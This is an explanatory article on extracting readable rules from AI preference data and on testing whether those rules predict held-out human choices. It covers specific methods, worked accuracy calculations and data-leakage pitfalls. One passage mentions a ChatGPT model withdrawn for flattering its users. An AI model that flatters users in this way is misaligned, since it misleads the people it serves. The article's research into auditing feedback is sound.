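# How well rules extracted from preference data predict unseen human judgements

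## What an extracted preference model is

Companies that build AI chat systems collect many human choices between pairs of responses and use them to train and rank models. An extracted preference model restates such choices as written rules. A language model reads a sample of the choices and writes rules that seem to account for them, such as "select the more concise response". Another procedure then applies the rules to pairs of responses to predict which one a person would pick. The rules are easy to believe because they are easy to read, but they may not predict choices that weren't used to write them. Researchers can measure whether they do.

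### Preference pairs and what they leave out

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response was preferred. The label usually comes from a human annotator, though language models supplied the labels in some large public datasets. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers collect comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen response need not be correct, since it only has to be preferred to the other one. Some annotators also grade how strongly they prefer the chosen response, on scales of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the grades to a binary label before training.

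Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the result of three draws, where $p$ is the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the responses and $y$ is the label:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Each factor can change independently, so "unseen" judgements can differ from the seen ones in several ways. For example, new people may label old prompts, or the same people may judge responses from a newer model. The responses being compared also limit what any method can extract. If both responses in every pair are polite, collecting more labels won't show whether people care about politeness.

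Developers use the pairs mainly for training and ranking. For training, they fit a reward model, a network that learns to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score, and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The best-known example of ranking is the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site converts the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that assigns each competitor a strength and uses any two strengths to calculate the probability that one competitor beats the other.

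Neither use requires anyone to know why a response won. A person may choose an answer for its accuracy, length or bullet points, or just because it did not refuse, and the label is the same in each case. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the format as collapsing all the evaluation criteria into a single comparison.

### Why people extract rules

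One reason to extract a preference model is to audit the feedback used in training. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe personality problems that conventional benchmarks missed, including a ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users and later OpenAI models that kept bringing up goblins. A readable account of what the feedback rewards might give earlier warning. The results of Movva and colleagues suggest what such an audit can find. They identify features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two texts into separately interpretable parts, and then check which features go with winning. In Arena's data, a response that refuses the request wins 31 percentage points less often, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a response that goes along with a violent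 or illegal request wins 14 points less often, so a developer who pools the two datasets is training on contradictory signals about refusal.

Another motive for extracting rules is cost. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. If a language model can apply rules extracted from a few dozen labelled pairs to thousands more, most of that expense disappears. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, call this annotation scaling and also propose writing a separate rule set for each user or group.

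Rules can also replace a reward model or supplement one. Reward models predict choices fairly well but give no insight into the reasons for them. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracted rules from 256 pairs, used a small language model to check each new response against every rule, and added the share of rules satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score. A chat model trained this way beat GPT-4 in 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark, after a correction for response length; the best baseline reached 16.8%. However, the checking model's instructions also demanded concision, so part of the gain on this length-corrected score may come from that demand rather than from the extracted rules.

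### Why the usual test is prediction

Extracted rules can be checked against the annotators' own reasons, but few datasets include those reasons. Community Alignment, a dataset about values, has written explanations for some of its choices, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of them with the features they had extracted. The explanation matched at least one of the four features active in that pair in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, since people describe their own reasoning badly and the explanations are often brief.

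Labels, on the other hand, exist for every pair. Findeis and colleagues therefore state the aim of Inverse Constitutional AI as a search for the rule set $c$ that lets a language model $M$ best reproduce the original labels:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the original preferences, $p_M(c)$ is the preferences the model gives when it follows $c$, and $n$ is the maximum number of rules. Without the cap, a list with one narrow rule per pair could reproduce the whole dataset but fail on new pairs. The cap reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a method that keeps the best-fitting rules will also keep some that fit by chance. Finding those rules requires testing on pairs that weren't used to select them. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for building scoring rubrics, uses a typical design of cross-validation on 1,000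 pairs followed by a check on 250 others from the same source dataset.

### Three roles

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates the work into three roles. The discoverer is a language model that reads labelled pairs and proposes rules. In Inverse Constitutional AI, it does this by explaining individual choices, and the method then prunes the candidate rules. The voting model applies each rule to each pair and returns A, B or "not applicable". The executor produces one prediction per pair. It may be a majority vote, a priority list that follows the most accurate applicable rule, or a decision tree fitted to the votes. It may also be an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the whole rule set and the pair, then picks a response without seeing the votes.

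The choice of executor can substantially change a rule set's predictions. A list of rules does not determine which response to choose when brevity favours one and accuracy the other, or when no rule applies, so the executor has to decide. Across three datasets and six language models, Clifford and colleagues found that an LLM judge and a majority vote using the same rules chose the same response on only 73% of test pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. An LLM judge can also fill gaps in vague rules with preferences from its own training, so its accuracy may be wrongly attributed to the rules. A fair test therefore also runs the same judge without any extracted rules (the default judge).

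An accuracy figure such as 65% therefore describes the rule set, the discoverer's choices behind it, the voting model and the executor together, rather than the text of the rules alone.

### Four quantities

Take $n$ pairs with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, each either A or B, and let $v_i$ be the voting model's vote for one particular rule on pair $i$. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Clifford and colleagues define two measures for a single rule:

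$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i \neq \text{N/A}] \qquad\qquad \text{rule accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[v_i = y_i]}{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[v_i \neq \text{N/A}]}$$

Coverage, which some papers call relevance, is the share of pairs to which the rule applies. Rule accuracy is calculated only on those pairs, so a rule that applies to two pairs in a thousand and is right both times scores 100%.

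For the system as a whole, let $\hat y_i$ be the executor's prediction on pair $i$ of some set of pairs $S$. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and the generalisation gap follows by subtraction:

$$\text{RA}_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \text{RA}_{\text{train}} - \text{RA}_{\text{test}}$$

A small gap does not by itself make a good model, because a system that guesses will score about 50% on both sets and have almost no gap.

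### An example by hand

In this example with invented data, a discoverer has proposed three rules for ten training pairs: prefer the more concise response (brevity), the one that gives a concrete example (example), and the one that answers without hedging (directness). A dash means the rule does not apply.

| Pair | Human choice | Brevity | Example | Directness | Majority vote | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
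| 1 | A | A | – | – | A | yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | – | B | yes |
| 3 | A | A | – | – | A | yes |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | yes |
| 5 | B | A | B | B | B | yes |
| 6 | A | B | – | A | tie, so A | yes |
| 7 | A | – | A | – | A | yes |
| 8 | B | – | B | A | tie, so A | no |
| 9 | B | – | – | – | tie, so A | no |
| 10 | A | – | – | – | tie, so A | yes |

The brevity rule applies to six of the ten pairs and is right on four of them, so its coverage is 6/10 = 60% and its rule accuracy is 4/6 = 67%. Using it alone as a predictor requires a policy for the other four pairs. Clifford and colleagues predict response A for ties. The same policy here gets pairs 7 and 10 right and pairs 8 and 9 wrong, so the reconstruction accuracy is 60%.

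The example rule has 50% coverage and 80% accuracy, and the directness rule has 40% coverage and 75% accuracy. Combining all three rules in a majority vote raises reconstruction accuracy to 80%. In pair 5, for example, the other two rules outvote the brevity rule, which is wrong. But the tie policy made four of the ten predictions (pairs 6, 8, 9 and 10) and got two right, as many as random guessing would on average.

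With the same rules and votes, a different executor that follows the most accurate applicable rule also scores 80%, but it gets pair 4 wrong and pair 8 right. The two executors agree on the other eight pairs, and the wording of the three rules doesn't indicate which executor applies them properly.

*Feedback Forensics* combines coverage and accuracy in one number called strength, which is coverage multiplied by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. When the order of the responses is random, kappa equals twice the rule accuracy minus one, so strength equals the number of right votes minus the number of wrong votes, divided by $n$. The example rule scores higher than brevity, (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3 compared with (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2, even though it applies to fewer pairs.

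If the majority vote then gets six of ten fresh pairs right, test reconstruction accuracy is 60% and the generalisation gap is 20 points. With only ten pairs, a single answer changes either figure by ten points.

### Explaining a dataset and predicting new choices

Training accuracy is sometimes enough. A developer who is about to train on a fixed set of pairs, and wants to know what those pairs reward, already has all the relevant data. As Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that correlates with the labels even if that feature did not cause people's choices.

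Findeis and colleagues relied on this reasoning in parts of *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They extracted rule sets for two Arena users who had made 9 and 12 choices, and for two demographic groups with 30 and 80 pairs, and tested each set on the data it came from. They judged not holding out test data "acceptable for the purposes of data explanation". To show that rules could label new data, they extracted rules from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others.

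A description of past choices is easily mistaken for a prediction. If brevity matches seven of a user's nine choices, that is only weak evidence that the user prefers brief answers and will choose one the tenth time. A rule that votes at random will match at least seven of nine choices with probability (36 + 9 + 1)/512, or about 9%. If a discoverer proposes a hundred such rules, on average nine will look at least 78% accurate, and a selection step will pick those nine. The rule sets for the two users may well capture real differences in taste, but without held-out choices there is no way to tell how much of the fit is due to chance.

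Other fields have the same problem. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes disciplines where researchers assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. According to *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, much of psychology has built intricate theories with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour.

The opposite mistake is to treat whatever predicts well as an explanation. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, considers this mistake ubiquitous in scientific uses of machine learning, and it is easy to make with extracted rules. Clifford and colleagues ran the same extraction method with two different language models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contested topics. An LLM judge using the resulting rule sets scored 65.7% and 66.0% on test pairs. One set emphasized understanding the user's concern and the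 context of relationships, while the other included rules about cashflow advice, cleaning steps and regular maintenance. The two scores don't show which set is closer to what the annotators cared about.

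## Extracting rules from preference data

An extraction procedure can use preference labels twice, first to propose rules that explain the choices and again to select the rules that match the most choices. Each use can overfit to accidents in the labels, such as a careless click or a run of pairs that happen to share a topic. Steps based only on the response text avoid this risk. Inverse Constitutional AI, *What's In My Human Feedback?* and *AutoRule* differ considerably in how much they depend on the labels.

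### Inverse Constitutional AI

The algorithm of Findeis and colleagues generates candidate rules and narrows them down in five steps, because it is impossible to search every list of English sentences for the one that best reproduces the labels.

1. Propose (uses the labels). For each pair, the discoverer sees which response won and writes several rules that might explain the choice, each in ten words or fewer. Two prompts go over every pair, because a single prompt rarely produced enough variety. One asks for any plausible rule. The other pretends that the annotator was hunting for bad responses and asks for rules that name a fault.
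2. Cluster (no labels). An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, sorts the rules into $k$ clusters. The choice of $k$ sets how many rules the algorithm will test and so drives the cost.
3. Sample (no labels). The algorithm picks one rule at random from each cluster and discards the others as duplicates.
4. Vote (uses the labels). The voting model votes on a batch of rules at once for each pair. It never sees the label, but the algorithm then compares its votes with the labels and counts the right and wrong votes for each rule.
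5. Filter (uses the labels). The algorithm drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs and rules that don't help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top $n$, which is usually five. Optionally, it clusters a longer list of leading rules and keeps the best from each cluster.

An LLM judge then applies the list to new pairs.

The model that proposes rules can't distinguish the reason for a person's choice from incidental differences between the two responses. Two responses differ in dozens of ways, and if a person clicked on the wrong one, the model will still write plausible rules for the click. Findeis and colleagues found that showing the model five pairs at once raised agreement with the labels in two of their four test settings and lowered it in the other two.

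Voting and filtering therefore have to provide most of the protection. When Findeis and colleagues replaced both steps with a random pick from the clusters, agreement fell in all four settings. In three of the settings, they scored the rules on the same pairs that produced them, so filtering was almost bound to help. In the fourth, they used separate test pairs from AlpacaEval with every label reversed, and agreement fell from 66% to 41%.

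The filter scores each rule alone, although the objective concerns the whole list, so five rules that all reward detail could each score well and add little to one another. When Clifford and colleagues reran the method, they instead built the list one rule at a time, each time adding the candidate that most raised the majority vote's accuracy on the training pairs, until they had 30 rules. This favours rules that correct each other's mistakes, but it also uses the labels for every addition, which gives it more chances to fit noise. Clifford and colleagues also found that many of the original method's candidates either apply to almost nothing or are so vague that they leave the decision to the judge. Their refinement, ICAI+, rewrites weak candidates using examples of where they fail.

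Ranking rules by right minus wrong votes favours broad rules over accurate ones. Findeis and colleagues tested some hand-picked rules on 7,490 PRISM pairs. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to 17.7% of the pairs and was right on 71.6% of those, which gives about 570 more right votes than wrong. A rule favouring overly lengthy responses applied to 96.9% of the pairs and was right on 57.7% of those, a margin of about 1,120, so the filter would rank it far higher.

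The filter also discards rules that are usually wrong, even though reversing them could make them useful. A rule favouring general and vague responses was right on 26.1% of the PRISM pairs it applied to, a margin of about −830. Reversing its votes would put it above the numbered-list rule.

### Some extracted rules

Findeis and colleagues publish the best, median and worst lists of rules from the repeated runs of each experiment. Every rule begins "Select the response that", and the table gives the rest of the sentence for a few rules.

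| Source of the choices | Rule |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, original labels | includes redundant information |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | provides more practical examples |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | contains incorrect or nonsensical logic |
| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | maintains the original order of entities |
| PRISM users from a region that favoured the model Mistral-7b | is concise and to the point |
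| One Arena user | provides context about the word "plagiarism" |
| Another Arena user | avoids abrupt or incomplete endings |

A rule favouring redundant information tops two of the three published lists for the original AlpacaEval labels. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators followed it consciously and treat it as a possible flaw in the data. Sampling noise may be a simpler explanation, since each list came from only 65 pairs. When they tested a nearly identical rule on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, it applied to 47 and correctly predicted the preference in 21 of those. The comparison is rough because a cheaper model cast those votes and 47 pairs are few. Still, the nearly identical rule did no better than chance on the full dataset, and its 7% coverage would have fallen below the algorithm's threshold.

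The problem is clearer for the Arena users. To capture individual taste, Findeis and colleagues changed the proposing prompt to require rules specific to the samples and forbid generic ones. The list that best reproduced one user's choices favours responses that avoid anachronisms, avoid stray remarks about exercise and explain the word "plagiarism". The list that did worst for the same user favours clear and accurate explanations, among other things. The lists were scored on the same choices that produced the rules, so memorised details raise the score, and the worst list looks more likely to apply to the user's next prompt. The 10% coverage threshold does little to exclude overly specific rules when there are so few choices. For the user who made nine, a rule that applies to a single pair has 11% coverage and passes.

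Rules extracted from invented data are easier to check. Findeis and colleagues built 30 pairs from three arbitrary preferences, which they list as cats over dogs, lemon over raspberry ice cream, and green over blue. The best list of extracted rules recovers the preferences for cats and lemon but contains two rules favouring blue. The best run matched 29 of the 30 labels, so the paper most likely states the colour preference backwards, an error a reader would not have spotted from a reward model's scores.

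### Clustering the pairs first

Kostolansky (2024) worked on the same problem in parallel, in an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, but ordered the steps differently. Kostolansky embedded the preference pairs, clustered the embeddings, had a language model write rules for each cluster, and tested the rules on held-out samples. The data were HH-RLHF and a synthetic version of it relabelled according to known rules.

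The clusters followed the topics of the conversations instead of the reasons for the choices, and the thesis concludes that the approach failed to extract a rule set. Findeis and colleagues add that the thesis never measures how well a complete rule set reproduces the labels, so its results can't be compared directly with theirs.

Kostolansky suggested several remedies. One was to extract rules from the bottom up, as Findeis and colleagues do by starting from single pairs. Another was sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

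### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva and colleagues work with the difference between the two responses in a pair. Two answers to the same question usually share a topic, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of the topic information that distorted Kostolansky's clusters.

Learning the features uses no labels. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers. For each pair, Movva and colleagues subtract one set of numbers from the other and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the result. Leaving out constant terms, the calculation is:

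$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B} \qquad z = \text{TopK}(W e_\Delta) \qquad \hat e_\Delta = D z$$

Here $W$ and $D$ are learned matrices, $z$ holds the values of 32 features, and $\hat e_\Delta$ is the rebuilt difference. The TopK operation sets all but the largest feature values in a batch of pairs to zero, which leaves about four active features per pair. The network therefore has to summarise each pair with the few features that best rebuild its difference. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if response B does. Tied pairs are also useful for training, because training doesn't use information about which response won.

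Describing the features uses no labels either. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs on which the feature has unusually large values and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads each description and marks which response fits it better on 300 other pairs where the feature is active. Movva and colleagues call the correlation between these marks and the feature's values the fidelity of the description. They keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

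On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. The same procedure run on the 32 main directions of variation in the embeddings (their principal components) yielded only 4.9, so the autoencoder contributes something. But with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity is 0.33. The descriptions are rough captions, and Movva and colleagues call them a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before relying on one.

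Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature $j$, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

The outcome $y$ is 1 if the person chose response A, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning among pairs with the same difference in length. Without the length term, features that mostly track length would appear among the leading preferences. Movva and colleagues make the coefficients easier to interpret by converting them into the change in predicted win rate when a response has more of the feature than the other response. To predict labels, they fit one regression to all the features.

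| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| PRISM | withholds personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | stresses sustainable, eco-friendly options | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | answers with a joke instead of advice | +3 | 11% |

The result on sustainability shows how a correct measurement can become a bad rule. Community Alignment's annotators tended to prefer responses that didn't mention sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, since three quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. The rule "Avoid mentioning sustainability" would predict these labels well but fail on a prompt about, say, reducing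 household waste.

Labels also influenced some decisions outside the regression. Movva and colleagues compared networks with 16 to 128 features partly on how well they predicted labels, and they left the prompt out of the embeddings after finding that it barely improved prediction on average. These decisions had only a few options, so they can't fit much noise. The data cleaning matters more because it removed close calls. On Reddit, they kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. On PRISM, where people ranked several responses, they predicted only the choice between the highest- and lowest-ranked. Scores on these datasets will therefore probably be higher than they would be on every choice that people made.

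### AutoRule

Wang and Xiong designed *AutoRule* to produce a training reward, so they had less reason to ask which rules matter most. In the first stage, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reads a prompt, two responses and the label, and explains why the user might have preferred the winner. Wang and Xiong keep the reasoning trace that the model writes before its final answer, and discard the answer. In the second stage, the same model lists the rules that each trace implies. The first two stages use the labels, but in the last stage the model only receives all the candidate rules in one prompt and merges those with similar meanings.

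Merging usually shrinks the list of candidate rules to 1–2% of its original length. For UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, 256 pairs yielded 25 rules after merging, which implies 1,250 to 2,500 candidates, or roughly five to ten per pair. Typical merged rules include "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation" and a rule about asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Rules taken from the final answers matched the labels about as often as those from the traces, but a chat model trained with the trace rules did slightly better.

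A model that has to explain a given preference label can nearly always produce a reason for it. In one published trace, DeepSeek-R1 compares two answers about zoos and conservation that cover nearly the same ground. The trace lists the losing answer's opening "Did you know" question as a weakness and the winning answer's mention of interactive exhibits as a strength. It also includes the comment that the question might be engaging, which would have supported the opposite label equally well.

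*AutoRule* has no filter for such rationalisations. Wang and Xiong kept all 25 rules and measured each one's agreement with the labels on 1,024 test pairs only after fixing the list. This avoids the selection step where Inverse Constitutional AI can overfit most easily, but it also leaves in any rule with a made-up justification. A language model supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so the rules and their agreement figures reflect a model's preferences directly and people's only indirectly.

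Wang and Xiong extracted a further 20 rules from expert judgements on half of the questions in MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions with follow-ups. Some of these rules seem to reflect individual questions. For example, one refers to Bayes' theorem and another to allergies and pregnancy.

A small model, Llama 3 8B, checks each response and outputs yes or no for each rule. The reward $r$ is the share of rules satisfied. Wang and Xiong rescale it to $10r - 7.5$ so that its range is similar to that of the ordinary reward model's score. With 25 rules, each satisfied rule adds 0.4 points.

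The same score can predict a choice between two responses by picking the one that satisfies more rules. A rule that doesn't apply counts as satisfied, so an irrelevant rule should add the same amount to both responses and cancel out. The rule checks are noisy. When Wang and Xiong ran them 100 times on a small set of responses with random sampling turned on, the more common answer came up 83.6% of the time for the UltraFeedback rules, where 50% would be chance. They turned random sampling off for training, which makes the answers repeatable but not necessarily right.

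### Free text or a measured feature

The designs leave a practitioner with different materials to work with.

| | Inverse Constitutional AI | *What's In My Human Feedback?* | *AutoRule* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that use the labels | proposing, counting votes, filtering | fitting the weights | explaining choices, writing rules |
| Form of a rule | a sentence | a number with a caption | a sentence |
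| Rules kept | 3 to 5 | about 20 | 20 to 25 |
| How rules combine | an LLM judge reads the list | fitted weights | equal weights |
| Work for a new pair | one model call | two embeddings and a formula | one model call per rule and response |

A rule written as a sentence is easy to edit. A developer who dislikes the rule about redundant information can delete it and relabel the data without it. However, the effect of a written rule depends on how the model applying it interprets the wording. A measured feature always has the same value for a given pair and network, but its caption only approximates what it measures. Copying the caption into a judge's prompt therefore introduces a different rule from the one used in the regression.

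Features also can't capture information that the embeddings leave out. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions from their datasets because they thought text embeddings were unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. A sentence such as "provides the correct and factual information", which Inverse Constitutional AI extracted from one of its synthetic datasets, can refer to correctness, but it's only useful if the voting model can check the facts.

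Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. They took ten rules per dataset from each method and tested which ones predicted the labels after controlling for length and the method's other rules. Of their 50 rules, 43 were statistically significant, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for formatted text in Arena's data and tended to produce general rules, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. It did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where 8 of its rules were significant in the joint test, compared with 4 from Movva and colleagues' method.

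The comparison probably favours the measured features a little, because they enter the regression as graded values while the sentences enter as votes for one response, the other or neither. Movva and colleagues suggest using the methods together because each finds things the other misses.

Money and computing time may be the deciding factors for large jobs. Extracting rules is cheap. Findeis and colleagues estimate that running the whole pipeline once on AlpacaEval cost about $2.20. Applying the rules can be slow. Training a model with *AutoRule*'s 25 checks per response took Wang and Xiong 15 hours, compared with 4 hours for the same algorithm without the rules.

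### One rule set or one per prompt

All three methods write a single rule set for the whole dataset. This keeps the result short enough to read and allows each rule to be tested on many pairs, but people want different things from a poem and a tax question. To account for this, rules can include conditions. One of *AutoRule*'s rules calls for vivid sensory detail only when the user explicitly requests it, and Findeis and colleagues used a prompt for individual Arena users that specifies rules of the form "select x over y if z". However, each condition lowers a rule's coverage, leaving fewer pairs to test it on.

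The features of Movva and colleagues can't express such conditions because the network takes only the responses as input. They argue that the prompt can often be inferred from the response, as when an answer opens by mentioning a trip to Rome on a $1,000 budget. That seems to hold for most of their datasets. On HH-RLHF, however, letting the prompt interact with the responses improved prediction noticeably, and they suggest prompt-dependent weights as future work.

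Some later methods write new rules for each prompt, which solves this problem, but they need another way to use the information in the labels. Findeis and colleagues tested a baseline that generates rules for each pair without seeing any labelled choices. Its rules read much like the extracted ones, but they always reflected the model's existing preferences. On the AlpacaEval pairs with reversed labels, the baseline did little better than the default judge, while the extracted rules helped a great deal.

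### Learned weights or a judge's discretion

Inverse Constitutional AI measures how well each rule predicts preferences, but passes little of that information to the judge. The final list is ordered by right minus wrong votes, but the judge's prompt doesn't indicate that the order has any meaning. The judge's instructions are to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random where they don't. For the Arena users, Findeis and colleagues added a stricter instruction that the judge should not follow its own opinion. They describe fitting a regression to weigh the rules as a promising extension.

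Equal weights, as in *AutoRule*, need no fitting and leave the executor no weights to decide, but they make the score depend on which rules were merged, so nobody deliberately chooses the balance between qualities. For example, the UltraFeedback list has one rule about conciseness and another about balancing thoroughness with brevity, so a short answer can earn credit twice, while a third rule rewards comprehensive detail.

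A regression handles both problems. It can give overlapping rules smaller weights and give a rule that predicts badly a negative weight, so it still uses the information in a rule like the one favouring vague responses. Thousands of pairs are easily enough to estimate weights for 32 features, but the nine or twelve choices of a single Arena user are far too few, and there an LLM judge's prior knowledge becomes an advantage. For individual annotators in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues first fit weights to other people's choices, then let only selected, low-risk weights, such as the one on paragraphs versus bulleted lists, shift towards the individual's own choices.

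## Choosing which judgements to hold out

A fair test of a rule set uses labels that had no part in writing, selecting or weighting its rules. These held-out labels can range from a random half of the same dataset to other people's choices between newer models, and the score means something different in each case. A rule set that predicts 65% of held-out choices from one dataset may be good enough to label the rest of that dataset but still fail to predict the choices of next year's users.

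### What can be new

A researcher can test on new prompts, people, response models or a whole new dataset, or simply on different pairs.

| What is new | How to build the split | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Assign pairs to the two sides at random | The rules can label more of the same collection |
| Prompts | Keep all pairs that share a prompt on one side | The rules carry over to questions that nobody in the sample asked |
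| Human annotators | Keep all of a person's choices on one side | The rules describe a population as well as the people sampled |
| Response models | Remove every pair with a chosen model's response from training | The rules will work on output from a newer model |
| Dataset | Extract rules from one dataset and test on another | The rules survive a change of site, instructions and users together |

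Most published tests hold out pairs. Findeis and colleagues extracted rules from 65 AlpacaEval pairs and tested them on 65 others. In another experiment, they extracted rules from 100 HH-RLHF pairs and used them to label 1,000 others, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Holding out pairs suits annotation scaling, in which a model labels the rest of a collection.

Holding out prompts matters most when a dataset has few of them. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a random split of its judgements would put nearly every question on both sides. Wang and Xiong therefore split it by question, using 40 to extract rules and 40 for testing, with five from each category in each half. However, they used the held-out questions to test the chat model they trained with the rules, with GPT-4 as the grader. To measure how often the rules matched human choices, they used the full set of human judgements,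 which may include judgements on the questions used to extract the rules.

People write their own prompts in datasets such as Arena and PRISM, which makes annotators hard to separate from prompts. PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people, about six each, so splitting it by person also largely splits it by prompt. A personal rule set should instead be extracted from a person's earlier choices and tested on their later ones.

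Holding out response models uses up data quickly. PRISM's conversations involve 21 models. If the dataset paired them evenly, holding out five would remove 43% of the pairs from training, and only 5% of all pairs would be between two held-out models. The split is still worth making, because rules can describe one model's habits instead of people's tastes. Findeis and colleagues' data for one demographic group consisted of 30 pairs that Mistral-7b had won, and their data for another consisted of 80 pairs that Llama-2-7b had lost. Any rule that picks the response in Mistral's style would fit all 30 pairs of the first group, whether or not its members like that style elsewhere. Choosing pairs by their outcome also leaves out the pairs that Mistral lost, which would be evidence against such a rule.

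A new dataset is the most demanding test and the hardest to interpret, because the prompts, people and models all change at once. The same problem can arise within one dataset. Accuracy fell sharply when Findeis and colleagues applied one demographic group's rules to the other group's choices, but the people, prompts and response models all differed between the groups, and any of these differences could have contributed to the drop. They also took candidate rules from 1,000 PRISM and Arena pairs and measured hand-picked ones on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs. They tested these rules individually, so the results don't show how well a complete rule set transfers.

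### How information leaks

Test data most often leaks into training when the same prompt appears in both. One PRISM prompt can yield three pairs, each setting the winning response against a different losing one. Three times out of four, a random even split will put some of these pairs in training and the rest in testing, so the winning response appears in both. For one demographic group, Findeis and colleagues avoided this by picking one losing response per prompt at random. Data can also leak when several people judge the same pair. Four annotators labelled each AlpacaEval pair, and Findeis and colleagues merged their votes into one majority label, so no pair could end up in both training and testing.

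The general remedy is to split by a stable prompt or conversation identifier, as the textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends, but identifiers don't catch reworded prompts. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), a study of training data written to reflect ethical frameworks, looks for these with an embedding model. It finds the most similar training prompt for each test prompt, then compares those similarities with the ones among the training prompts. The median similarity was 0.45 for test prompts and 0.50 for training prompts, and no test prompt appeared word for word in the training data. The test questions were therefore new but covered familiar topics.

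Swapped copies can also leak test pairs into the training set. Language models tend to favour the response in a particular position, so researchers add a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the label flipped. If they do this before splitting the data, a test pair may be the mirror image of a training pair. Clifford and colleagues swapped responses but didn't specify whether they split the data first. They probably did, because their 520 training and 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval add up to 648, the number of distinct pairs in the dataset, and their AlpacaEval test scores for the original extraction method all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 128. Swapped copies also add no independent judgements, so 128 pairs and their mirror images still count as 128 judgements.

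Tuning on the test set is harder to notice because nothing is copied. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings of a prompt on 128 test pairs, and each wording has a true accuracy of 65%. If the wordings' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 73% on average. Wordings mostly fail on the same pairs, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it grows with each wording tried.

The number of rules is a setting of this kind. Findeis and colleagues chose five after trying several values on one of their synthetic datasets, so the choice may have inflated their score on that dataset but not on AlpacaEval. Clifford and colleagues chose 30 after plotting accuracy against the number of rules, but they don't say whether the plot uses training or test pairs. The curves are nearly flat beyond 20 to 30 rules for most datasets, so any advantage from choosing the number on test pairs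 is probably small. They gave ICAI+ different thresholds for some models and datasets without explaining how they chose them. They were stricter with the filtering and rewriting inside ICAI+, which used up to 100 pairs, all from the training data.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) has a cleaner design for a related task. Participants wrote instructions for a model and refined them against test cases they added along the way. The researchers then scored the final instructions on 20 items used only for this test.

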